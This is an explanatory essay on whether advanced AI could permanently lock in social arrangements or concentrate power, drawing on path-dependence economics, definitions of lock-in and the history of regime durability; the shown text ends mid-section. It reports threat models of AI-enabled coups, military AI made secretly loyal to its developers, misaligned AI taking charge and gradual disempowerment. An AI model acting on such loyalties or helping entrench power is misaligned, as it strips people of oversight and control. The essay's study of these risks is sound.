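# Could AI Change Society Permanently? Arguments about Lock-in, Power Concentration and Irreversible Change

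## The claims and the ideas behind them

Advanced artificial intelligence might change society in ways that later generations could not reverse. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have defended three claims of this kind. AI could make some social arrangements, such as a government or a ruling ideology, last for centuries or far longer. It could give very few people control of the most important decisions. And it could cause changes that nobody can undo, including changes that nobody chose. The claims overlap, but none implies the others. A small group might seize power and lose it within a decade, and a law protecting everyone's rights might last a million years without concentrating power.

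Writers on the subject also defend claims of different strength. The claim that AI makes a permanent dictatorship possible is about technology. The likelihood of such a dictatorship depends on what governments, companies and voters do. Whether permanence is bad depends on what becomes permanent, and few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery.

### AGI, alignment and the intelligence explosion

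Most of the arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not exist yet. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The definition includes cost as well as skill, since employers and generals will replace people only with machines they can afford. The researchers do not assume AI far beyond human ability, and they think their conclusions might hold even for systems well below human level in some areas.

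In late 2026 the strongest AI systems fall short of that standard, but they can carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People still do most physical work.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Nobody has a dependable method for doing this with very capable systems, and failure could leave AI systems themselves in charge. Better alignment lowers this risk of permanent change but may raise another, because a fully obedient AI workforce would serve a tyrant as readily as it would serve a hospital.

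An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results from AI systems doing AI research. Better systems would do better research, which would produce even better systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the first project to automate its research might pull far ahead of its rivals. It also says that the explosion may never happen, or may slow down and let rivals catch up. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, so AI research is already partly automated, but this doesn't establish how fast progress could become.

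### Path dependence

Economists studied how societies get stuck long before anyone connected the subject with AI. They use the term "path dependence" for cases where a later outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. The standard example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early machine so that its typebars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines with other layouts soon appeared, and some had no typebars to jam, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

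David's explanation depends on touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was taught on Remington's keyboard. Typists had reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and offices had reason to buy the one that most typists knew. Retraining a typist also cost more than refitting a machine, so manufacturers adapted their keyboards to the typists.

David compared the process to Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this without end. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3.

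After two draws, the chance of having seen two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. All three counts are equally likely, and the pattern continues. A particular sequence of *n* draws containing *k* reds has probability

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

in whatever order the reds come. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the chance of exactly *k* reds is 1/(*n*+1) for every *k* from 0 to *n*. In the long run the share of red settles at some value, and, as Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains, that value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Before the first draw, in other words, the final share could be anything.

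The outcome soon becomes less open. Suppose *r* of the urn's *t* balls are red. After the next draw, the share of red rises to (*r*+1)/(*t*+1) with probability *r*/*t*, and otherwise falls to *r*/(*t*+1). The average of these, weighted by probability, is *r*/*t*, so the expected final share always equals the current share. A red first draw therefore raises the expected final share from 1/2 to 2/3.

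| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends above one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Red, red | 3 red, 1 blue | 3/4 | 7/8 |
| Red, red, red | 4 red, 1 blue | 4/5 | 15/16 |

Late draws have little effect on the final share of red balls. When the urn holds 500 red balls among 1,000, drawing another red one raises the expected final share from 50 per cent to about 50.05 per cent, whereas the first draw moved it by almost 17 percentage points. The first ten draws account for five-sixths of the variance in the final share, even though the drawing continues forever.

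Small changes to the rule lead to different outcomes. If a colour's chance of being drawn rises more than in proportion to its share, one colour eventually takes over the urn, and luck in the early draws decides which. Pemantle presents this version as a model of monopoly, and it fits QWERTY better than the basic urn does. If each draw instead adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour, the share of red eventually returns to one half, because even a small, steady supply of the losing colour is enough to undo the effect of the early draws.

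That result holds only given unlimited time. With 1,000 balls against one, the number of draws must grow, on average, more than 10<sup>150</sup>-fold to halve an early lead. With 1,000 against 100, a 45-fold increase is enough. The dispute about permanence under AI is similar. Some source of change, such as dissent, a foreign rival or a slow shift in values, may survive under almost any regime, but it also has to be strong enough to have an effect in the time available.

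In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that lock-in can arise even when people choose rationally. He imagined two groups of buyers, one preferring technology A and the other technology B, where each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Puffert's survey of this literature, *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Buyers who prefer A start with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, buyers who prefer B start with the reverse, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first, people buy the technology they prefer. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even those who prefer B do better with A, and from then on everybody buys A. A won because of the order in which the first customers happened to arrive, and a small subsidy for B will no longer reverse the outcome.

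The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. After ninety adoptions, B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But each buyer compares only the current values and picks A, so nobody adopts B.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, objected that people who can see a bad outcome coming have reason to prevent it. For example, the owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. They also disputed the keyboard evidence. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and they cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent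 at most. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. Foresight may not even help, because Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse.

So QWERTY is a reasonable example of accidents settling a standard, but it doesn't illustrate well how a society can get stuck with something much worse than the alternative. Railway gauge shows more clearly how a standard can persist. George Stephenson took the 4 feet 8½ inches between the rails from the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it. The gauge has outlasted all the original equipment because new wheels and track had to be compatible with those already in use.

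The objection about foresight is the most relevant one for AI. People can avoid a harmful arrangement if they recognise it early and still have the means to prevent it. The more worrying arguments about AI are mostly that people will recognise such an arrangement too late or will no longer be able to prevent it.

### Why rulers and owners need other people

Most of those arguments share the premise that rulers and owners now need many other people: workers to produce things, soldiers and officials to obey orders, and taxpayers to fund the state. This gives ordinary people some leverage even where they have no vote, because they can strike, desert, emigrate or revolt. If AI could do the work, staff the army and produce the revenue, much of that leverage would disappear.

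80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. Anyone running a project of that size has to persuade a large workforce that it is good, or at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. 80,000 Hours also argues that governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, since such citizens are more productive, pay more tax and rebel less. A state that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have less reason to do so.

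Obedience matters most for a regime's survival. Many governments have fallen because the army or the security forces launched a coup, or stood aside while others did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in the Forethought analysis that this danger would vanish if AGI systems aligned with the regime's goals took over the critical jobs. A popular revolt without help from inside the state would still be possible in principle, but they think it would be hopeless if the regime were powerful enough relative to the population.

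The argument makes three assumptions, and each could be wrong independently of the others. The first is that the need for cooperation has restrained rulers, which is a question about history. The second is that AI can replace that cooperation in full, though it may do so only gradually. A government that no longer needs taxpayers but still relies on human soldiers has to worry about mutiny. The third is that the machines obey the ruler. A dictator who replaces generals with software may instead depend on the company that supplies it, and 80,000 Hours takes seriously the possibility that developers could make military AI systems secretly loyal to themselves.

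Finally, the argument holds only if no new restraint replaces the old one. If many firms sell AI of similar quality, citizens and opposition parties will have capable systems of their own. 80,000 Hours also mentions that AI could make government more transparent and direct democracy more practical. The premise supports a fairly strong claim about what could happen, but it gives much less support to predictions about what will happen.

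### How the debate developed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced one of the subject's first technical terms, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a write-up of remarks from 2002, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it "perpetually stable".

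He did not regard this as bad in itself. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states cannot, because each acts for itself. The drawback is that a bad singleton would lack the neighbours that can invade a failing state today, take in its emigrants or set it a better example.

In a preview for Econlib (2005), an economics site, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the main totalitarian regimes had been so short-lived, and whether this was inherent or a matter of luck. His answer was that succession had weakened them. After Stalin and Mao died, the leaders who followed them relaxed the system. A regime could try to raise more reliable heirs by sealing them off from the outside world, but it would then fall behind freer rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its heirs without this risk. Caplan therefore saw political danger in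 the same unification that Bostrom saw as a possible cure for global problems.

In his chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. The 5 per cent figure is quoted here from a later Econlib post (2008). Caplan admitted that it involved guesswork, and added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

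The philosopher Toby Ord brought the subject into the study of existential risks, which are threats to humanity's whole future. In *The Precipice* (2020), he counted permanent dystopia as an existential risk alongside extinction. He distinguished dystopias that a small group enforces from those that nobody wants and those that people want by mistake. The philosopher William MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to the lock-in of values and described AGI as a likely cause.

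Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman turned these worries into a specific technical claim in an analysis that other writers date to 2022. They claimed that, with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years. In Forethought's text, they state explicitly that the claim is about feasibility, and they say little about whether anyone would want to build such an institution.

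In 2025 and 2026 attention shifted to how most people might lose power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, without any planned takeover. Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI in place of human supporters to seize a state illegitimately. 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. It reports that experts disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or the manipulation of information matter most, and it knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk.

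## What counts as lock-in, irreversible change and extreme power concentration

Writers on AI use "lock-in" for keyboard layouts, constitutions and human extinction, and they disagree about what these have in common. The disagreement affects some of the most worrying cases. For example, rule by a dictator who could step down but never will counts as lock-in under one definition but not another.

### Three definitions

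In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as getting stuck with a bad set of futures. He considers lock-in to have occurred when key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change", a test that Forethought quotes in *AGI and Lock-in*.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. They also define global value lock-in as a change after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than the values they might have ended up with before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. Global value lock-in need not last forever, but it must last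 for at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is.

Pólya's urn gives a numerical example of lock-in. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn is put back along with another of the same colour. Before the first draw, a 95 per cent range for the long-run share of red is 2.5 to 97.5 per cent. Once the urn holds 500 red balls among 1,000, the range is about 47 to 53 per cent. The share is then largely locked in, although the drawing never stops and a long run of blue is still possible.

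The probabilities in this definition are those that a hypothetical observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating things like the weather as random. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives a case that shows why this matters. A dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI. Only its inner circle knows that nobody can overthrow it, and everyone else has good reason to keep hoping. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, but a definition based on ordinary people's beliefs could wrongly date it to the day they learn the truth.

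Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, treats lock-in as a large amount of something more general. MacAskill looks for effects that meet three conditions:

- They could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way.
- On average, they will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life, assuming that life is long.
- They change how good we should expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

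He calls this persistent path dependence. He thinks the 2023 definition of lock-in is the best available, but points out that it has no sharp boundary, because nobody can say exactly when uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction "significant".

Both Forethought works reject the test of whether anyone can change the outcome. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that it requires deciding who has which options, which is difficult when someone has created a mind to dislike certain changes. For example, an AI system that runs a country's courts might have a built-in aversion to amending the constitution. It has the power to allow an amendment, but people could argue endlessly about whether it "can", and it is easier to reason about the chance that it will. MacAskill objects that the test excludes rulers who shape society in a certain way and continue to do so indefinitely, even though they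 could change their minds at any time. He regards this as one of the central cases that the term should cover.

### When nobody can undo a change

The word "irreversible" has similar problems. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. His later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), gives a more useful definition, in which a loss is irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if what people can do is not enough.

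Sometimes restoration is physically impossible, as when the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies and the information needed to restore it is lost. Even here, Greaves warns against requiring strict impossibility before calling a change irreversible, since there is a tiny but nonzero chance that a quantum fluctuation would restore an extinct humanity atom for atom.

In other cases restoration is possible but costs too much. Engineers know how to convert the world's railways to a different gauge, but nobody will pay for it. This kind of permanence can weaken as people become richer or technology makes the change cheaper. Software has made it almost free to change a computer's keyboard layout, though the typist still has to learn the new one.

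A change may also last because nobody is both willing and able to reverse it, even if reversing it might be physically easy and cost almost nothing. For example, a population may be unable to remove a dictator who could give up power but doesn't want to. Many of the arguments about AI concern this situation. Evidence about technology alone isn't enough to settle them, because they also depend on what powerful people and AI systems will want.

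All three obstacles come in degrees, so it makes sense to compare them by the probability of reversal. Ord argued for a similar approach before he wrote *The Precipice*. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) considered a totalitarian world regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escaping. A definition of existential catastrophe that requires permanence could exclude this regime, which seems wrong because it is the kind of thing people should try to prevent. But it also seems odd to include the regime if humanity later escapes. They proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, meaning its average value weighted by probability.

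Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5. If escape later becomes impossible, it falls to 0. Each event destroys most of the expected value that remained, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two catastrophes. Greaves reaches a similar verdict about a regime with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown. She adds that the threshold for a "large fraction" is somewhat arbitrary, and that 50 per cent and 90 per cent would both be reasonable.

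A terrible event need not be permanent. In another of Greaves's examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people who live in torment, and then everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as that from extinction, but the world isn't locked into a new state. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society's collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable. To show that a collapse is permanent, one has to explain why recovery will remain out of reach, not just show that it hasn't happened yet.

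### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why irreversible choices need special treatment. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the same idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*.

Suppose the road is worth 100 if the planners build it now and 90 if they wait ten years. People may turn out to value the forest at either 40 or 140, with equal probability, and the planners will know which in ten years.

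| Plan | If the forest is worth 40 | If the forest is worth 140 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Never build | 40 | 140 | 90 |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 90 (build) | 140 (keep the forest) | 115 |

A planner who replaces the uncertain value of the forest with its average, 90, will build at once, since 100 is more than 90. But waiting is worth 115. Henry proved the general result that using averages in this way leads to irreversible decisions more often than is best, even for people who do not mind risk.

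The benefit comes from learning. Without new information in ten years, waiting would be worth only 90, whatever the planners then chose. Economists call the difference of 25 the quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. The argument is simplest for all-or-nothing decisions like this one. If the planners could clear any amount of forest, the best amount to clear now would depend on further details.

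A generation that could make its laws impossible to amend would be in a similar position, except that it would be uncertain about ethics and politics as well as costs. But waiting helps only if the option remains available. If there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that somebody else will seize the land during the ten years and make it worthless forever, the planners do better to build now. People who fear that a rival will lock in bad values can use the same reasoning to justify locking in their own first.

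### Hard cases

The three definitions agree about the clearest cases and disagree about several others.

| Case | Ord: almost impossible to change | Finnveden and colleagues: uncertainty falls sharply | MacAskill: persistent path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The QWERTY keyboard | No, though costly | Yes for the layout, but it matters too little | No |
| The US Constitution | No | Unclear | Only if its influence lasts far longer |
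| A world dictator who might relent | No | Only if relenting is unlikely | Yes |
| A society that reflects and settles on stable values | No | Yes, if it could have settled elsewhere | Yes, if it could have settled elsewhere |
| A civilisation that cycles within narrow bounds | Yes for the bounds | Yes | Yes, if the bounds were avoidable and affect its value |

MacAskill argues that even the effects of extinction, seemingly the simplest case, are less certain than people assume. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos. If both chances are treated as one half, the region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. For anyone who expects the replacements to be as good as humanity, extinction is then about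 75 per cent less bad than it first appears. These are guesses, but they show that how bad even an irreversible event is in the long run depends on what comes after it.

QWERTY meets only the first of MacAskill's conditions. The layout could easily have been different, but nobody expects the arrangement of keys to affect how good the distant future is.

The US Constitution is harder to judge. Americans have amended it 27 times, and courts have reinterpreted much of the rest. MacAskill nevertheless thinks the document may turn out to have had an extremely lasting effect, if the United States wins a race to build superintelligence and then bases AI-enforced institutions on the same liberal ideas. No one in 1787 could have predicted this, so whether the Constitution was a lock-in event may depend on whether one judges by what people could have foreseen or by what later happened.

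The definitions differ most clearly over a dictator who might give up power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would say that such a regime is stable against everything except the dictator's own decisions, so the final outcome remains open if there is a fair chance that the dictator will step down. MacAskill agrees that it remains open in principle, but he still counts the takeover as persistent path dependence because it changes how likely different outcomes are. A dictator will often want to entrench the regime, and can avoid ever hearing the opposing arguments that moral progress often depends on.

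A society might debate its values for thousands of years and reach conclusions that it is unlikely to abandon, while remaining willing to listen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition of lock-in does not distinguish this society from one where somebody rashly imposed their current opinions, and that both would have locked-in values. But if careful reflection would have led almost any society to the same conclusions, there was little uncertainty to begin with, and so no lock-in. The definition is neutral about whether lock-in is good, so preferring one of these societies to the other requires a separate moral judgement.

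MacAskill argues that lock-in cannot simply mean that a state of society persists. A civilisation might grow, collapse and recover every few centuries without ever leaving its home planet. No particular condition would last, but the range of possible futures would be narrow. He makes a similar point about whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligence. The winning government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how well things go in the long run.

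### How low the yearly risk has to be

Since these definitions turn on what lasts, it helps to know what a long life requires. Suppose that a regime has the same chance *h* of ending in every year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is

$$(1-h)^n$$

and its half-life, the time at which it has an even chance of still existing, is

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-h)}$$

A 1 per cent yearly chance of ending gives a half-life of 69 years.

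| Yearly chance of ending | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 693 years | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | Practically zero |
| 0.0001% | 693,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |
| 0.00007% | 1 million years | 99.9% | 50% |

An even chance of lasting a million years therefore requires a total yearly risk of failure of about one in 1.4 million. If there are five independent, equally likely causes of failure, each must have a yearly chance of about one in 7 million.

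An institution's past durability is weak evidence that it will last a million years. The US Constitution has been in force since 1789, but a constitution with a 0.3 per cent risk of failing each year would have about an even chance of lasting that long and no realistic chance of reaching a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make the risk low enough for such stability by removing the usual causes of failure. Their case has to rest on those causes because no historical record is long enough to test it.

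The calculation also assumes that the risk is known and constant. Someone who gives an institution an even chance of lasting a million years might mean that its risk of failing is one in 1.4 million each year. Or they might think there is an even chance that its design works almost perfectly, and expect it to fail within a century if it doesn't.

The risk could also fall over time. MacAskill imagines a world government that secures its power for 10 years, uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, with each stage twice as long as the last. Seventeen stages cover more than a million years. If each stage has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the government has a 17 per cent chance of surviving all of them. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it has an 84 per cent chance. The government would not need extreme stability at the start, but it would need it eventually because the later stages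 are so long. The last one lasts about 655,000 years, and a 10 per cent chance of failure over that period means a yearly risk of about one in 6 million.

A regime can last a much shorter time and still be permanent for the people alive at the time. One with a half-life of 69 years would probably outlast most of the adults who saw it begin.

### Power and extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. The word "including" makes the newer definition broader, so it also covers someone who meets no resistance because they control what people believe.

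They call power concentration extreme when AI allows one actor or a small group to do three things:

- **Acquire power.** The power may be economic, political, military or ideological. It might come from exclusive access to the best AI systems, from control of the chips and data centres that run them, or from combining AI with an existing advantage such as a state's security forces.
- **Disempower most people severely.** The actor has to use the power. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, but possessing this resource does not by itself take away most people's influence.
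- **Entrench the result.** The new order sustains itself, and others cannot meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Entrenchment is a separate condition because people who gain power often lose it. The generals who seized Argentina in 1976 shut almost everyone else out of government and killed thousands of opponents, yet they had left office by the end of 1983. Lock-in can also happen without any concentration of power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of many independent groups colonising space in different directions. Once they are far enough apart, they may never be able to coordinate again, even though none rules the others.

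Gradual disempowerment also falls outside this definition, because nobody gains control. For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment requires only that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to get it back. People could reach that point by handing decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason.

Stead and Hobbs list five ways power could become entrenched. Two would free a leader from depending on senior officials or on ordinary workers and soldiers. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could protect the leader from foreign or commercial rivals. Values built into AI systems could survive the leader's death and gradual changes in public opinion. Finally, society could become unable to function without the systems the leader controls.

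Any one of these might remove a common cause of a regime's fall, but the other causes would remain. Suppose a regime faces five independent threats, each with a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending it. Its half-life is about 14 years. If AI eliminates four of the threats, the half-life rises only to about 69 years, because the fifth remains.

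## Why past political orders changed or lasted

Most political orders have ended within a few centuries, and most dictatorships within a few decades. Whether AI could change this pattern depends on what ended them. In their Forethought analysis, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four sources of instability: foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete or that its items never overlap.

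### How long states, regimes and dictators last

Two studies of past states found that they did not become safer with age. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, analysed 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average. Their lifespans fitted a constant yearly risk of collapse, so an old empire was about as likely to fall in a given year as a young one. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*, studied 324 pre-modern states and found that the risk rose for about two centuries and then levelled off.

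Modern dictatorships have been much shorter-lived. In *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999), the political scientist Barbara Geddes compared three kinds of dictatorship that existed after 1945. The last two columns below assume that a regime's risk of ending is the same every year.

| Type of order | Average life | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 100 years |
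|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient empires (Arbesman) | 220 years | 0.5% | 63% |
| Single-party regimes (Geddes) | about 23 years | 4% | 1% |
| Personal dictatorships (Geddes) | about 15 years | 7% | 0.1% |
| Military regimes (Geddes) | about 9 years | 11% | Under 0.001% |

Even the ancient empires had a yearly risk more than 6,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years.

### Invasion and outside influence

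Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire was about a century old when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a society without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The Tokugawa government, which had ruled since 1603, fell 15 years after the fleet arrived.

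Foreign armies also keep regimes in power. The New York Review of Books describes the Soviet army as the ultimate guarantor of communist rule in Eastern Europe, most visibly when it crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Those regimes collapsed in 1989, once Moscow would no longer send troops.

AI would remove the threat of foreign intervention only indirectly, by helping one state or alliance to dominate the world or by making defence much easier than attack. No world government has existed, so nobody knows how long one would last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

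### The death of rulers

Caplan argues that succession undid Soviet and Maoist ideology. He notes on Econlib that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping began moving China towards a market economy after Mao died. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, he adds that revolutions tend to bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and that there is little hope of improvement until the whole founding generation has died. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Stalin would still rule Russia if he had found a way to live forever.

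The researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees. He used a database of political leaders to model how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power, and then removed the effect of age. In the model, this lengthened the average dictator's rule only from about 12 years to about 16. Few dictators stay in power until old age ends their rule, because the people around them usually remove them first.

An average rule of 16 years means a yearly risk of losing power of about 6 per cent. At that rate, if Stalin had not died in 1953, he would have had a 1.5 per cent chance of still being in power in 2018, when 80,000 Hours interviewed Sandberg. Caplan's estimate implies a yearly risk of only 0.3 per cent. But Sandberg's average includes many new dictators, who face the greatest danger because they still have rivals, whereas Stalin had killed most of his. Lock-in also depends more on exceptional dictators than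 on typical ones. If one in fifty unageing dictators could rule for a thousand years, they would add about 20 years to the average. Sandberg's data could not include such dictators, since every ruler in them aged.

A ruler's death creates an opportunity for change, but it doesn't guarantee reform. In *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) attributes Khrushchev's and Deng's victories in their power struggles to prestige, compromising information and control of the security forces more than to the appeal of their policies. Less reform-minded rivals might have won in the same way. In North Korea, the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son while keeping its political system.

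Other dictators have managed succession too. *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies* (2011) examines 258 non-monarchic rulers since the Second World War. It reports that elites accepted the ruler's son as heir where the regime had no experience of choosing a leader through a party. Where the ruler had risen through a party, the successor usually came from that party.

AI could weaken this source of change by speeding up medical research that ends ageing, or by running institutions that need no heirs. Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has already risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while the average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives may explain part of this, but dictators may also have become better at keeping power.

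### New technology

New technology can favour new values and new rulers. Farming allowed larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept inequality. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, which helped end the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in Western Europe.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give two reasons why new technology might stop changing who holds power. A civilisation could eventually invent every major technology, or one coalition could become so dominant that no invention would let a weaker group overtake it.

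But before either happens, AI would probably make technological upheaval worse. Forethought's analysis suggests that if AI systems think much faster than people, humans could see a great deal of political turmoil within a single year. Rulers might then need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for the rest of their lives. Once they had built such institutions, making them last much longer might take little extra effort.

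### Rebellion from within

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy 30, assassins 20 and foreign intervention 16.

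AI could reduce the danger of coups more directly than the other dangers, because a ruler with machines that obeyed orders would no longer need the officers who launch coups. If AI eliminated coups and nothing else changed, the risk of forcible removal would fall by about two-thirds, and a ruler's expected time before being overthrown would rise from 12 years to about 37. Permanent rule would also require removing the remaining dangers.

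Dictators also face a choice between able subordinates and safe ones. Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that rulers tolerate threatening lieutenants because only skilful people can get the regime through a crisis. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes dictators who choose loyalty over competence because repression has made losing power worse for them. Nobody is then able to stop a disastrous decision, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union. AI advisers that were both capable and obedient could remove this dilemma, though advisers that told the ruler only what he wanted to hear would make it worse.

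### Does the distant past still affect countries today?

A regime may fall while its laws, habits and inequalities survive. Economists have tried to measure this persistence by comparing places with different histories.

In the best-known study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argued that disease influenced which institutions Europeans built in their colonies. Where settlers could survive, they came in large numbers and demanded property rights and limits on government. Where most newcomers died, colonisers set up states to extract wealth, as the Belgians did in the Congo. In the Sierra Leone Company's first year, 72 per cent of its European settlers died. A British committee rejected an island in the Gambia River as too deadly even for convicts, who were sent to Australia instead.

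A simple comparison of rich and poor countries can't show that institutions cause wealth, because rich countries can also afford better institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore used historical death rates among European soldiers, sailors and bishops as an "instrument", meaning something that they assumed affects income today only through institutions. In 64 former colonies, they estimated how strongly these death rates predict present income and present institutions, and divided one by the other:

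$$\frac{\text{effect of mortality on income}}{\text{effect of mortality on institutions}} \approx \frac{-0.57}{-0.61} \approx 0.94$$

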